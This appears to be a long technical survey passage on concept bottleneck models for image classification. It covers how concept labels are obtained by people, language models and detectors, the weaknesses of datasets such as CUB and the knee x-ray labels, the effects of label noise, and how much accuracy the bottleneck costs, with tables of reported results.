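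| Dataset | Concept accuracy, 10% of labels | Concept accuracy, all labels | Task accuracy, 10% of labels | Task accuracy, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 90.9% | 96.4% | 67.7% | 79.8% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 96.5% | 95.9% | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| White blood cells (WBCatt) | 94.0% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Skin lesions (7-point) | 73.7% | 77.2% | 70.1% | 75.9% |

Missing labels lowered task accuracy by 12 points on the bird dataset but did not lower it on the animal or blood cell datasets. The concept accuracies on the bird dataset are also misleadingly high, because most of the concepts are usually absent.

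Increasing the number of labelled birds per species from one to five raised task accuracy on CUB modestly, from 66.7% to 70.1%. Hu and colleagues obtained 74.3% from Label-free CBM, which uses no human concept labels. But Label-free CBM reached only 41.9% on the blood cells and 55.4% on the skin lesions, where SSCBM did much better. Hu and colleagues attribute those low scores to the small number of classes, which gives a language model little material for proposing concepts.

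Removing SSCBM's heatmap estimate lowered concept accuracy on CUB from 90.9% to 80.6% at the 10% setting. Without the nearest-neighbour estimate, accuracy was 91.0%, so the neighbours contributed almost nothing there. They helped more on the skin lesions, where removing them lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

### Choosing which labels to buy

SSCBM takes the labelled images as given, but a developer with a limited budget can also choose which values to pay for. This is called active learning. The usual approach is to ask about whatever the model is least sure of, measured by entropy. For a concept with predicted probability p, the entropy in bits is

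H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p = 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. In the crow example, the probabilities were 0.9 for black wing, 0.7 for red belly and 0.8 for thick beak, giving entropies of 0.47, 0.88 and 0.72. The first question for the annotator would be about the red belly, which has the highest entropy.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) applies this rule to models that combine predicted concepts with logical rules. The developer can request individual concept labels or all the labels for the image with the highest total entropy. Requesting individual labels avoids paying for concepts the model already predicts with confidence, but an annotator who has opened an image can often label several concepts at little extra cost.

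Entropy doesn't measure how much a concept matters to the final prediction. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), which trains models to score outputs according to human preferences, tests a rule that multiplies uncertainty by influence. A simplified version for the crow model multiplies each entropy by the size of the concept's weight (3, 4 and 1), which gives 1.41 for black wing, 3.53 for red belly and 0.72 for thick beak. Thick beak drops from second place to last because even a wrong value would hardly change the crow score. Another rule in the paper estimates how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

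Active learning helps most with rare concepts. In the robotics experiments, random questions worked well when positive examples were common, but targeted questions helped more as positives became rarer. Many bird concepts are rare, so most labels collected at random would be "absent".

All these rules depend on the model being uncertain about the concepts it gets wrong. A network can be confident about a wrong concept, particularly if the error doesn't hurt its label predictions, and then the concept label that would correct it is never requested. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) reports that the uncertainty of standard models of this kind is often uninformative. Methods such as BEARS, which aim to make concept uncertainty more reliable, needed fewer concept labels to fix the errors.

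### Converting a trained network

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced in 2023, add a bottleneck to a trained network. This greatly reduces the number of concept labels needed, because the network already turns images into useful features.

For each concept, the developer collects some images that show it and some that don't, and passes them through the frozen backbone. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of feature vectors. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector v, which points from "absent" towards "present". Each new image with features z gets a concept score by projection onto that vector:

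score = (z · v) / ‖v‖²

If z = (2, 1) and the concept vector is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the concept's score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. The developer repeats this for all concepts and trains a sparse linear layer, one with few nonzero weights, to predict the class from the scores. The concept vectors work like linear probes, but the class prediction is computed only from their scores, so a user can intervene by editing a score.

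The method still needs class labels, as well as example images for each concept, though these images can come from another dataset. If each concept needed 100 examples, 112 concepts would take 11,200 judgements, less than 1% of the number needed to fully annotate CUB.

If the backbone is CLIP, the developer can skip even these examples. CLIP places images and text in the same vector space, so its vector for the phrase "black wing" can serve as the concept vector. A person or a language model then only has to supply the phrases.

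### Letting pretrained models name and detect the concepts

Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), automates both choosing and detecting concepts. The developer gives the language model GPT-3 the class names and asks for features that help to recognise each class. A filter then removes phrases that are too long, nearly repeat a class name or another phrase, or describe features that don't seem to appear in the training images.

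CLIP then scores every remaining phrase against every training image, and these scores replace the human concept labels. The developer trains a linear projection W_c from the backbone's features so that each output follows CLIP's scores for one phrase across the images. The developer then trains a sparse linear layer W_f to predict the class from these outputs. The backbone can be a network that specialises in birds. CLIP is no longer needed once training ends.

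"Label-free" refers only to concepts, since the last step still needs a class label for every training image. The projection also has a weakness. As Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, accuracy can stay high even when the concepts are random strings, because two linear maps in a row amount to a single one.

LaBo (Yang et al., 2023) generates far more candidate phrases than it needs, then selects a subset for each class. A subset scores higher if its phrases match images from only a few classes, which helps tell classes apart, and if they cover different features. A greedy procedure adds whichever phrase raises the combined score most until the subset is full. LaBo passes CLIP's scores directly to a linear layer without training its own concept predictor, so CLIP has to run for every new prediction.

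VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), replaces CLIP's graded scores with labels from an object detector, Grounding DINO. Given an image and a phrase, the detector returns boxes around regions that match the phrase, each with a confidence score. VLG-CBM discards low-confidence boxes and labels a concept as present if any box remains. It then trains the concept predictor on these yes-or-no labels with cross-entropy, as it would on labels from people. It can also add cut-outs of the boxes to the training images, so that the model learns to recognise a concept such as a beak without relying on the background.

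| Method | Who chooses the concepts | What detects them during training | Human labels still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | Experts | Human labels | Class labels and all concept labels |
| SSCBM | Experts | Some human labels, plus pseudo-labels | Class labels and some concept labels |
| Post-hoc | Experts or a language model | Example images or CLIP | Class labels, and examples unless CLIP is used |
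| Label-free CBM | Language model | CLIP | Class labels |
| LaBo | Language model, then automatic selection | CLIP | Class labels |
| VLG-CBM | Language model | Grounding DINO | Class labels |

Filtering doesn't catch every bad phrase. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined the published CUB concept lists from Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and LaBo. Label-free CBM's list includes "a Mohs hardness of 10", a property of diamonds, and VLG-CBM's includes "a trackpad or mouse". All three include descriptions of bird sounds, such as "a loud caw", which no photograph can show. The lists are also longer than the human set, which has 112 concepts. Label-free CBM uses 370, VLG-CBM 723 and LaBo at least 2,000.

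### Do machine labels match expert labels?

Debole and colleagues tested the detection step by itself on three datasets, giving the models the experts' own concept lists. Shapes3d consists of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, such as "red floor" and "cube shaped object". CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts for predicting gender, such as "bangs" and "eyeglasses". The third dataset was CUB, with its usual 112 concepts.

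Debole and colleagues compared labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA. LLaVA is a language model that accepts images, and they prompted it for a yes or no on each concept. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the labeller finds. They used macro averages, which give each category equal weight however rare it is.

| Labeller | Shapes3d precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | CUB precision / recall |
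|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO came close to the experts on the birds but was poor on the other two datasets. The worst results were on the simplest pictures, the artificial scenes of Shapes3d. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes look too unlike the photographs these models were trained on. Some Shapes3d concept names, such as "slightly big object", are also hard to apply without seeing the whole range of sizes.

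The prompt told LLaVA the class of each image before asking about a concept, so LLaVA could sometimes answer from general knowledge. For example, a language model told that a photograph shows a crow can report a black wing without finding one in the picture. This inflates agreement where the class determines the concepts and could mislead where it doesn't. On CelebA, the class in the prompt was the person's gender, and the model trained on LLaVA's labels scored 0.99 on a leakage measure that runs from 0 to 1. The prompt may partly explain this score, though VLG-CBM scored 0.92 on CelebA with a different labeller.

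Debole and colleagues then trained complete models and compared them with a standard bottleneck model that learned from expert labels. The table gives the average ROC-AUC for the concepts, followed by the F1 score for the final label. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Shapes3d concepts / label | CelebA concepts / label | CUB concepts / label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.69 |
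| LLaVA labels | 0.17 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.95 | 0.43 / 0.66 |
| LaBo | 0.31 / 0.76 | 0.38 / 0.97 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.31 / 0.96 | 0.41 / 0.99 | 0.25 / 0.68 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.24 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 0.60 |

On CelebA, every model with machine labels predicted gender at least as well as the expert-labelled model but had much worse concepts. Label-free CBM did nearly as well as the expert-labelled model on the other two datasets, again with poor concepts. A developer who looks only at task accuracy could therefore miss that the concept names are wrong.

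The absolute concept scores are harder to interpret. Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5, so an average of 0.17 would mean that the model ranks images backwards for most concepts, which seems unlikely. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable, and it agrees with the separate precision and recall results.

The automated methods normally choose their own, larger concept lists, and Debole and colleagues acknowledge that their task results on CUB are lower than the published ones for this reason. But longer lists may raise accuracy only through leakage, and they don't make the detector better at recognising a grey throat. A more serious limitation is that the labellers were small. Debole and colleagues expected bigger vision-language models to label more accurately, though with more computation, so the figures shouldn't be read as a limit on what models in 2026 can do.

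A developer can check a newer labeller without annotating a whole dataset. If an expert reviews 200 randomly chosen "present" labels, the estimate of precision will usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true value. To find missed concepts, the expert also needs to review a sample of the "absent" labels. The check is worth doing when people will see the concepts, because Bogani and colleagues found signs that inaccurate concepts reduce users' trust in a model.

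### Adding a few human labels back

Some of the same researchers have since combined machine and human labels. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) keep the vision-language model for its image features and ask an expert to label all the concepts on a small share of the images. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical method, then predicts labels for the remaining images from labelled images nearby in feature space and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

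This resembles the nearest-neighbour step in SSCBM but adds an uncertainty estimate. An image far from all the labelled ones gets an uncertain prediction, so it is a good candidate for the expert to label next. Debole and colleagues report more accurate concept predictions than those of models trained only on machine labels, even when the expert labels only 1% of the data. The probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning they more closely matched how often the concepts were present.

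The 2025 test trained on 4,800 CUB images, and 1% of those is 48 images, or 5,376 concept values. Labeling them at 1.2 seconds each would take under two hours. But 48 images can cover at most 48 of the 200 species, and a concept that occurs in one bird out of 50 would appear about once. A sample this small works best if the expert picks images that include rare concepts or uses the uncertainty estimates to choose them.

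Better procedures can also improve machine labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) has a model label images in grids of 25, marking whether one concept is present in each image. Labelling all of CUB this way would take about 53,000 queries instead of 1.3 million. The method needs even fewer because it labels only part of the data. It records each concept as present, absent or unlabelled, and excludes images with no concept labels from concept training.

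The images for each concept, both those where it seems active and those where it doesn't, come from a balanced mix of classes. If every example of "black wing" were a crow, g could learn to detect crows instead of black wings.

### Finding a small set of concepts without concept labels

Long machine-made lists also create work, because somebody has to read them. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a bottom-up method to find a shorter list. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a backbone's features from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few for each input. These patterns have no names at first. The method also needs a teacher, usually an ordinary classifier trained on the same features with class labels.

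AnyBottle adds patterns to the bottleneck one at a time. In each round, it fits the teacher's outputs as closely as it can with the patterns chosen so far, and calculates the remaining errors R. It then looks at the images with the largest errors and finds regions that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck. Patterns that are active in those regions become candidates. Each candidate j, with activations c_j across the images, gets the score

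s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

and the highest score wins. Suppose the bottleneck underestimates the teacher's "chainsaw" score by 2 on two images and is exact on two others. A pattern with activation 1 on just the two problem images scores 4/√2 ≈ 2.83. A pattern with activation 1 on all four scores 4/2 = 2, because it also responds where nothing needs fixing. In one run on everyday objects, the eleventh round added a pattern for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

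Once the list of concepts is complete, AnyBottle trains the final predictor on randomly shortened versions of it. Each version keeps the concepts that were added first, so the predictor learns to work with any number of them and can stop after fewer concepts on easy images. It reached 90% confidence that one photograph showed a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

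Over six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than its teacher. Choosing patterns at random took 231 concepts and left a gap of 2.1 points. On news articles, about 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear probe on 31,477 active patterns. Skin lesions were harder, and AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy on them and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

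In the last step, an automated agent proposes a name for each pattern and tests it on edited images, for instance by changing an object's colour to see whether the pattern responds to colour or shape. This would be impractical for a dictionary of thousands of patterns, but it is feasible for a short list. Stammer and colleagues still recommend that a person check the names, and say that how to verify the automated naming remains an open problem.

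The method can't replace an expert's list when users need particular concepts. If a radiologist wants the model to report bone spurs, the dictionary may not contain a pattern for them. AnyBottle also selects patterns because they reproduce the teacher's predictions, so if the teacher relies on a hospital's marking in the corner of an x-ray, that marking can become a concept. A radiologist reading 145 concept names has a reasonable chance of noticing it if the agent named it correctly.

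## How sound are the datasets used to test these models?

Concept labels take so much work that most researchers reuse datasets that already have them. Much of the evidence about these models depends on the bird labels in one dataset, CUB. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) looked at 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020, 72 of which used CUB. The next most common dataset appeared in 22 papers, and the knee x-rays (OAI) in six.

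### How CUB got its concept labels

CUB has 312 yes-or-no attributes for each photograph, in 28 groups such as wing colour and beak shape. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk supplied the answers and recorded how sure they were and whether they could see the relevant part of the bird. Each answer came from one worker, who was not a bird expert. Many attributes are hard to tell apart. Koh and colleagues note that one worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous, a reddish brown.

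Koh and colleagues cleaned up these answers by majority vote within each species. If workers had marked an attribute in more than half of a species' photographs, Koh and colleagues labeled it "present" in every photograph of that species. Otherwise, they labeled it "absent" in all of them. They then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species. Later papers generally reuse this version. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) does so because the original labels are so noisy that the vote improves overall performance, but it warns that the vote can make a model less fair.

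Suppose a species has 60 photographs, which is about the average for CUB. The wing is black in 44 of them, brown in eight that show young birds, and hidden in the other eight. Workers mark "black wing" in 42 of the 44 photographs where it is visible and miss it in two. Since 42 is more than half of 60, all 60 photographs get the label "black wing". This majority vote corrects the two mistakes, but it also gives eight young birds the wrong colour and assigns a wing colour to eight photographs that show no wing.

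Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions but consider the labels mostly right. Training adds more errors of the same kind because developers usually crop the training images at random. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* points out that a crop can cut off the wing while the label for its colour stays.

### What the vote does to the results

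Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the voted labels match the workers' original answers on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rises to just 84% for the answers that workers were most certain about, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement. Some of it probably still comes from worker error, since people can be certain and wrong.

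A concept predictor that reproduced the workers' answer for every photograph would therefore score about 82% on the voted labels. Koh and colleagues' models scored about 97%. To score that high, a model has to predict the species' typical features, even for parts of the bird the photograph doesn't show.

In CUB, the voted concepts give every species its own fixed pattern of 112 zeros and ones. A network that recognises a crow from its general appearance can therefore output the crow pattern and get every concept right without examining the wing. The full pattern is also enough to identify the species, which is why models reach almost 100% task accuracy on CUB once someone corrects all the concepts. Using hard concepts doesn't stop a network from relying on these patterns, because they already consist of zeros and ones.

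The workers' original answers contain much less information about the species than the voted labels do. Saralajew and colleagues trained three types of classifier on those answers, without the images, and the best one identified 37.5% of the test birds. Models trained on the voted labels often exceed 70%. A model that uses the images could legitimately score above 37.5%, because the answers contain mistakes and a network can detect shades of colour that a yes or no doesn't record. But a score above 70% on CUB isn't evidence that the model identified the bird from the attributes visible in the photograph.

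The vote also makes simulated interventions look better than real ones would. Koh and colleagues corrected the model's concept predictions for visible parts using the voted labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, so each correction helped the model identify the species. A real user who saw a young bird's brown wing would enter "brown", and the model would treat this as evidence against the right species.

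*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) compared corrections based on species-wide labels with corrections based on individual workers' answers. Accuracy was markedly higher with the species-wide labels, partly because pooling many answers removes mistakes of the kind a real user would make.

### Knee x-rays, labelled one at a time

The x-ray concepts can't serve as a code for the severity grade in this way, because radiologists scored each x-ray separately. The labelling was also more careful. Two radiologists read each x-ray for severity and joint space narrowing, and a third helped settle the more important disagreements. Only one reader scored the other concepts, such as bone spurs.

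These labels are incomplete, however, because radiologists scored every concept except joint space narrowing only for participants with a grade of 2 or higher (on the original scale of 0 to 4) in either knee at any visit. Koh and colleagues entered zeros for everyone else. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist saw none or that no radiologist checked, and whether one checked depended on the grade, which is what the model has to predict. The zeros also made it impossible to distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades. They dropped eight of the 18 concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays.

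### Other common datasets

| Dataset | Size | Concepts | Type of concept label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788 bird photographs | 112, from 312 | Class-level, by vote | Labels describe the species, not the photograph |
| OAI | 36,369 knee x-rays | 10, from 18 | Instance-level, by radiologists | Some zeros mean that nobody looked |
| Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) | 37,322 animal photographs | 85 | Class-level | Some concepts are invisible |
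| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of faces | 40 | Instance-level | Subjective concepts, no natural task |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest x-rays | 14 | Instance-level, from written reports | Findings missing from a report count as absent |
| Playing cards | 10,000 images per version | 52 or 11 | Exact | Artificial images |
| UMNIST (sums of digits) | 25,000 sampled examples | 10 | Exact | Much simpler than real tasks |
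| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 photographs of objects | Depends on the method | Machine-made | No human labels to check against |

AwA2 has the same problem as CUB, to a greater degree. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that its 85 attributes are defined for each of 50 animals, so 4,250 values describe the whole dataset. The attributes include "fierce" and "solitary", which a photograph seldom shows, so a model can predict such attributes reliably only by recognising the animal.

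CelebA has no separate label to predict, so researchers make one from its attributes. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), for example, uses the eight most balanced attributes for both the concepts and the task. Skirzyński and colleagues object that correcting such concepts often has no practical purpose. People don't need to correct a predicted facial feature so that a model can better judge whether someone is attractive.

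For CheXpert, software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) counted uncertain findings as present and unmentioned ones as absent. They used 13 of the 14 observations as concepts and the remaining one, "no finding", as the label. This makes the task partly circular, because "no finding" is true by definition when none of the diseases is marked as present.

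Furby and colleagues also created the playing cards dataset, where each concept is a card and the label is the rank of a three-card poker hand. In UMNIST, by Collins and colleagues, each example is a set of ten handwritten zeros and ones. The concepts record which digits are ones, and the label is the sum of the digits. These labels are exact, so annotation errors can't explain a wrong prediction.

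CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have only class labels. Most work on them uses concepts made by pretrained models, with the faults described in the previous section. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead takes its ImageNet concepts from a separate dataset that outlines the parts of objects, such as wheels and paws, so the concepts can at least be checked against the image.

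### How much annotators disagree

CUB's original data can't show how reliable individual workers were, because it doesn't record who gave which answer. Collins and colleagues therefore recruited 89 people online to relabel some of the test photographs. Each person described two birds using all 28 groups of attributes, so the new dataset, CUB-S, has 89 × 2 × 28 = 4,984 answers. Participants could assign probabilities to several options, such as a 70% chance that a beak was dagger-shaped and a 30% chance that it was pointed.

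People who saw the same photograph often gave very different answers, especially about the shape and pattern of the wing. Eye colour was easy, but answers about the colour of the upperparts varied more. Participants put too little probability on unlikely options and too much on likely ones, so corrections entered with 100% confidence were sometimes wrong. Most people were reasonably well calibrated overall, partly because it was easy to give zero probability to the many rare options, such as "purple". They also gave substantial probability to attributes missing from the standard set of 112, so the filter used to produce that set may remove things that people see in the pictures.

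These results probably overstate the disagreement on a typical CUB photograph, because the tested models had repeatedly misclassified about half of the photographs used. The interface also affected the answers, since its default value was 50% and an unusual number of answers were exactly 50%. Collins and colleagues measured calibration against the average CUB answers for each species, which aren't definitive either.

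The models handled these answers poorly. When Collins and colleagues simulated an ideal procedure that always picked the human answer that would help the model most, accuracy rose at first but fell as the last answers were added. Training on uncertain labels only partly solved the problem. On UMNIST, where Collins and colleagues could set the level of uncertainty, a moderate amount in the training labels made models more robust to uncertain corrections, but too much was harmful.

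The certainty ratings in the original CUB data are useful, although the standard version discards them. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave language models the attributes that workers had marked for a bird and asked them to pick its species from seven to nine candidates. Including whether workers had rated each answer as a guess, probably right or definitely right improved the F1 score in all nine comparisons, by between 2.0 and 7.8 percentage points. The test shows that the ratings help to separate good answers from bad ones, although it didn't use concept bottleneck models.

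### Training on wrong concept labels

Park and colleagues measured the effect of labelling errors by flipping each concept label in CUB and AwA2 with a fixed probability and training models on the altered labels. Their main experiments used independent training, although the survey by Knab and colleagues lists the model as sequentially trained.

| | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
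| CUB, concept accuracy | 96.5% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| CUB, task accuracy | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% |
| CUB, task accuracy with all concepts corrected | 99.8% | 95.7% | 53.1% |
| AwA2, concept accuracy | 78.5% | 78.1% | 75.3% |
| AwA2, task accuracy | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |

Flipping just 10% of the labels lowered task accuracy on CUB by 16.6 points. With 40% flipped, the model was still less accurate after every concept was corrected than a model trained on clean labels was without any corrections. The errors had therefore damaged the label predictor f as well as the concept predictor g.

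The "no flips" column uses the voted labels, which differ from the workers' answers on 18% of pairs. These differences barely lower the measured accuracy because every bird of a species has the same voted labels, so a network can learn them as a code for the species. Random flips vary from image to image, which makes the code unreliable. On this benchmark, inconsistent labels therefore reduce measured accuracy much more than labels that are consistently wrong about what a photograph shows.

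On AwA2, flipping labels reduced the jointly trained model's concept accuracy much more than its task accuracy, so task accuracy alone understates the damage. With 40% of labels flipped, task accuracy fell from 88.8% to 81.7%, while concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%. The model still recognised most of the animals, but its concepts no longer reliably explained its predictions.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of the CUB concepts were susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. The definition guarantees some difference, since it selects the concepts whose accuracy fell most, but not one this large. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction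 were all susceptible.

Random flips make "present" labels especially unreliable for rare concepts. If 5% of birds have a property and 40% of labels are flipped, 3% of all birds are correctly marked as having it and 38% are wrongly marked, so only about one in 14 "present" labels is right. Human annotators are unlikely to make errors like this, because they confuse red with rufous far more often than they report purple wings at random. Park and colleagues also tried flipping labels only within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, and found broadly similar losses.

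Their remedy has two parts. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters w where the training loss L stays low even after a small change ε:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

where ρ limits the size of the change. The second part asks a person to correct the concepts the model is least certain about. The table shows task accuracy on CUB.

| Training | Corrections | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
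|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 74.3% | 50.3% | 4.0% |
| SAM | None | 79.0% | 54.2% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary | Ten at random | 76.8% | 62.1% | 6.3% |
| Ordinary | Ten most uncertain | 87.0% | 82.0% | 10.7% |
| SAM | Ten most uncertain | 90.9% | 85.1% | 12.4% |

SAM helped about as much without flipped labels as with them, so it seems to improve training on CUB generally rather than specifically correct for labelling errors. Choosing the right concepts to correct made a much larger difference when 20% of labels were flipped. Nothing restored the model's accuracy when 40% were flipped. The corrections in these tests were also all accurate, whereas a user's mistakes reduced accuracy more in a model trained on flipped labels than in one trained on clean labels.

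*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* changes the concept loss. During training, the model draws a concept value at random from its own predictions and learns from the label only if the two differ. On average, this multiplies the usual update by the probability the model gives to the opposite of the label, so a label with a predicted probability of 0.5 produces half the usual update. The method doesn't filter out wrong labels to which the model gives a low probability, since a wrong label at 0.1 still produces 90% of the usual update. The paper reports better results than with cross-entropy on three datasets, with and without added errors.

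### What a sound benchmark would need

The concept labels should describe what each image shows, with "not visible" recorded separately from "absent". Several people should label at least the test images, so that researchers know how much disagreement to expect. Concepts should occur in many combinations. Furby and colleagues found that varied combinations and accurate labels were both critical for models to base each concept on the right part of the image. Researchers also need to know how well the true concepts determine the task label, and the task should be one where correcting a concept is useful.

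No common dataset meets all these conditions. CheXpert comes close on label quality because eight radiologists labelled its 668 test images, so a developer can train on its cheaper labels and test on the radiologists' labels. CUB-S records human uncertainty in detail but covers too few photographs to train on. Two other bird datasets address narrower problems. SUB contains generated images of birds with an attribute that their species normally lacks, and TravelingBirds changes the backgrounds of bird photographs.

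The synthetic benchmarks of Skirzyński and colleagues offer the most control. One contains 7,680 different robots, each defined by nine body features, such as the shape of the head or feet. The researcher chooses the rule that sorts robots into two types based on these features, and can make a feature rare, hard to see or absent from the concept list. Researchers can therefore tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data, which they can't do with CUB.

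In the other benchmark, the model has to decide whether a completed Sudoku is valid. The 27 concepts represent whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and the label is "valid" only if all 27 are true. If a model gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject about 24% of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). The benchmark also measures how much work the model saves, defined as the share of boards it handles minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. A model that handles 40% of boards while people check 10% of the concepts saves 30% of the work.

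Artificial data can't show how often such failures occur in practice. Its labels are unambiguous, such as whether a robot's head is square or round, but two radiologists can disagree about whether a joint space has narrowed.

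## How much accuracy does the bottleneck cost?

The accuracy lost to a bottleneck is the difference in accuracy between a concept bottleneck model and an unconstrained model built on the same backbone. The unconstrained model is usually a linear probe trained to predict the class, or an ordinary network trained end to end. The bottleneck model can be less accurate for three reasons. The concept set may omit information that the label depends on, the concept predictor g may get concepts wrong, or the label predictor f may be too simple to combine the concepts correctly.

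### Separating the three losses

Each loss has a different remedy, so it helps to measure them separately. A developer with true concept labels can train two label predictors on them, one very flexible and one of the same type the finished model will use. The results in this table are hypothetical.

| Model | Accuracy | Loss it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible predictor, true concepts | 95% | 5 points from missing information |
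| The model's own f, true concepts | 88% | 7 points because f is too simple |
| The same f, predicted concepts | 76% | 12 points from errors in g |
| Unconstrained model | 84% | |

The three losses add up to 24 points because they measure the distance from a perfect score. The unconstrained model scores only 84, so the bottleneck lowers accuracy by only 8 points (84 − 76).

The test must use hard concepts, because leakage through soft values can make predicted concepts give higher accuracy than true ones, as happened in the x-ray models with a single concept. On the bird dataset (CUB), all birds of a species share the same concept labels, so the first two losses are almost zero and nearly all the accuracy loss comes from g.

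*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes three artificial tasks in which the other two losses dominate. The models predicted the concepts accurately, and f was a single linear layer. The second column gives the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, which follows from how the tasks are defined.

| Task | Best possible with true concepts | No bottleneck | Hard concepts | Soft concepts |
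|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100% | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% |
| Trigonometric | 75% | 98.5% | 77.8% | 98.4% |
| Dot | 75% | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% |

In the XOR task, the input is two numbers between 0 and 1. The two concepts are whether each number exceeds 0.5, and the label is 1 if exactly one concept is true. A linear label predictor f can get at most three of the four concept combinations right, and cross-entropy training pushes its predicted probability towards 50% for all four. The concepts determine the label completely, so all of the lost accuracy comes from f.

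In the trigonometric task, the model predicts whether the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, but the relevant concepts give only the numbers' signs. In the half of cases where the signs differ, the concepts don't show which number is larger in absolute value, so a model that uses only the signs has to guess, which limits its accuracy to about 75%. The model with hard concepts stayed close to that limit. The model with soft concepts reached 98.4%, most likely because its probabilities also indicated how large the numbers were. A soft model can therefore have no accuracy gap even when its concept set is incomplete.

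The Dot task combines both problems. The model must predict whether two random arrows are less than 90 degrees apart, and each concept indicates which side of a fixed line one arrow points to. Two arrows on the same side are less than 90 degrees apart three quarters of the time, so the missing information lowers accuracy by about 23 points. Checking whether the sides match is again an XOR rule. A linear f can't express it, which lowers accuracy by another 27 points.

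### Current gaps on photographs

Tapli and colleagues measured the gap for models that get their concepts from GPT-3 and their concept scores from a vision-language model. Their framework, CBM-Suite, trains a small non-linear network to predict those scores from a frozen backbone, and then trains a linear f. The figures below use ResNet-50 as the backbone and SAIL as the vision-language model. ImageNet100 contains 100 kinds of object, and Places365 contains 365 kinds of scene.

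| Dataset | Plain bottleneck | With distillation | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

The plain models are 9.0 and 13.7 points behind the probe. Distillation recovers about a third of the first gap and an eighth of the second.

Other combinations do much better. The next table shows how many percentage points lower the distilled models score on ImageNet100 than a probe on the same backbone.

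| Backbone (probe accuracy) | SigLIP scores | CLIP scores | FLAIR scores | SAIL scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (91.30%) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| DINOv2 (92.72%) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Franca (94.10%) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Perception Encoder (96.56%) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

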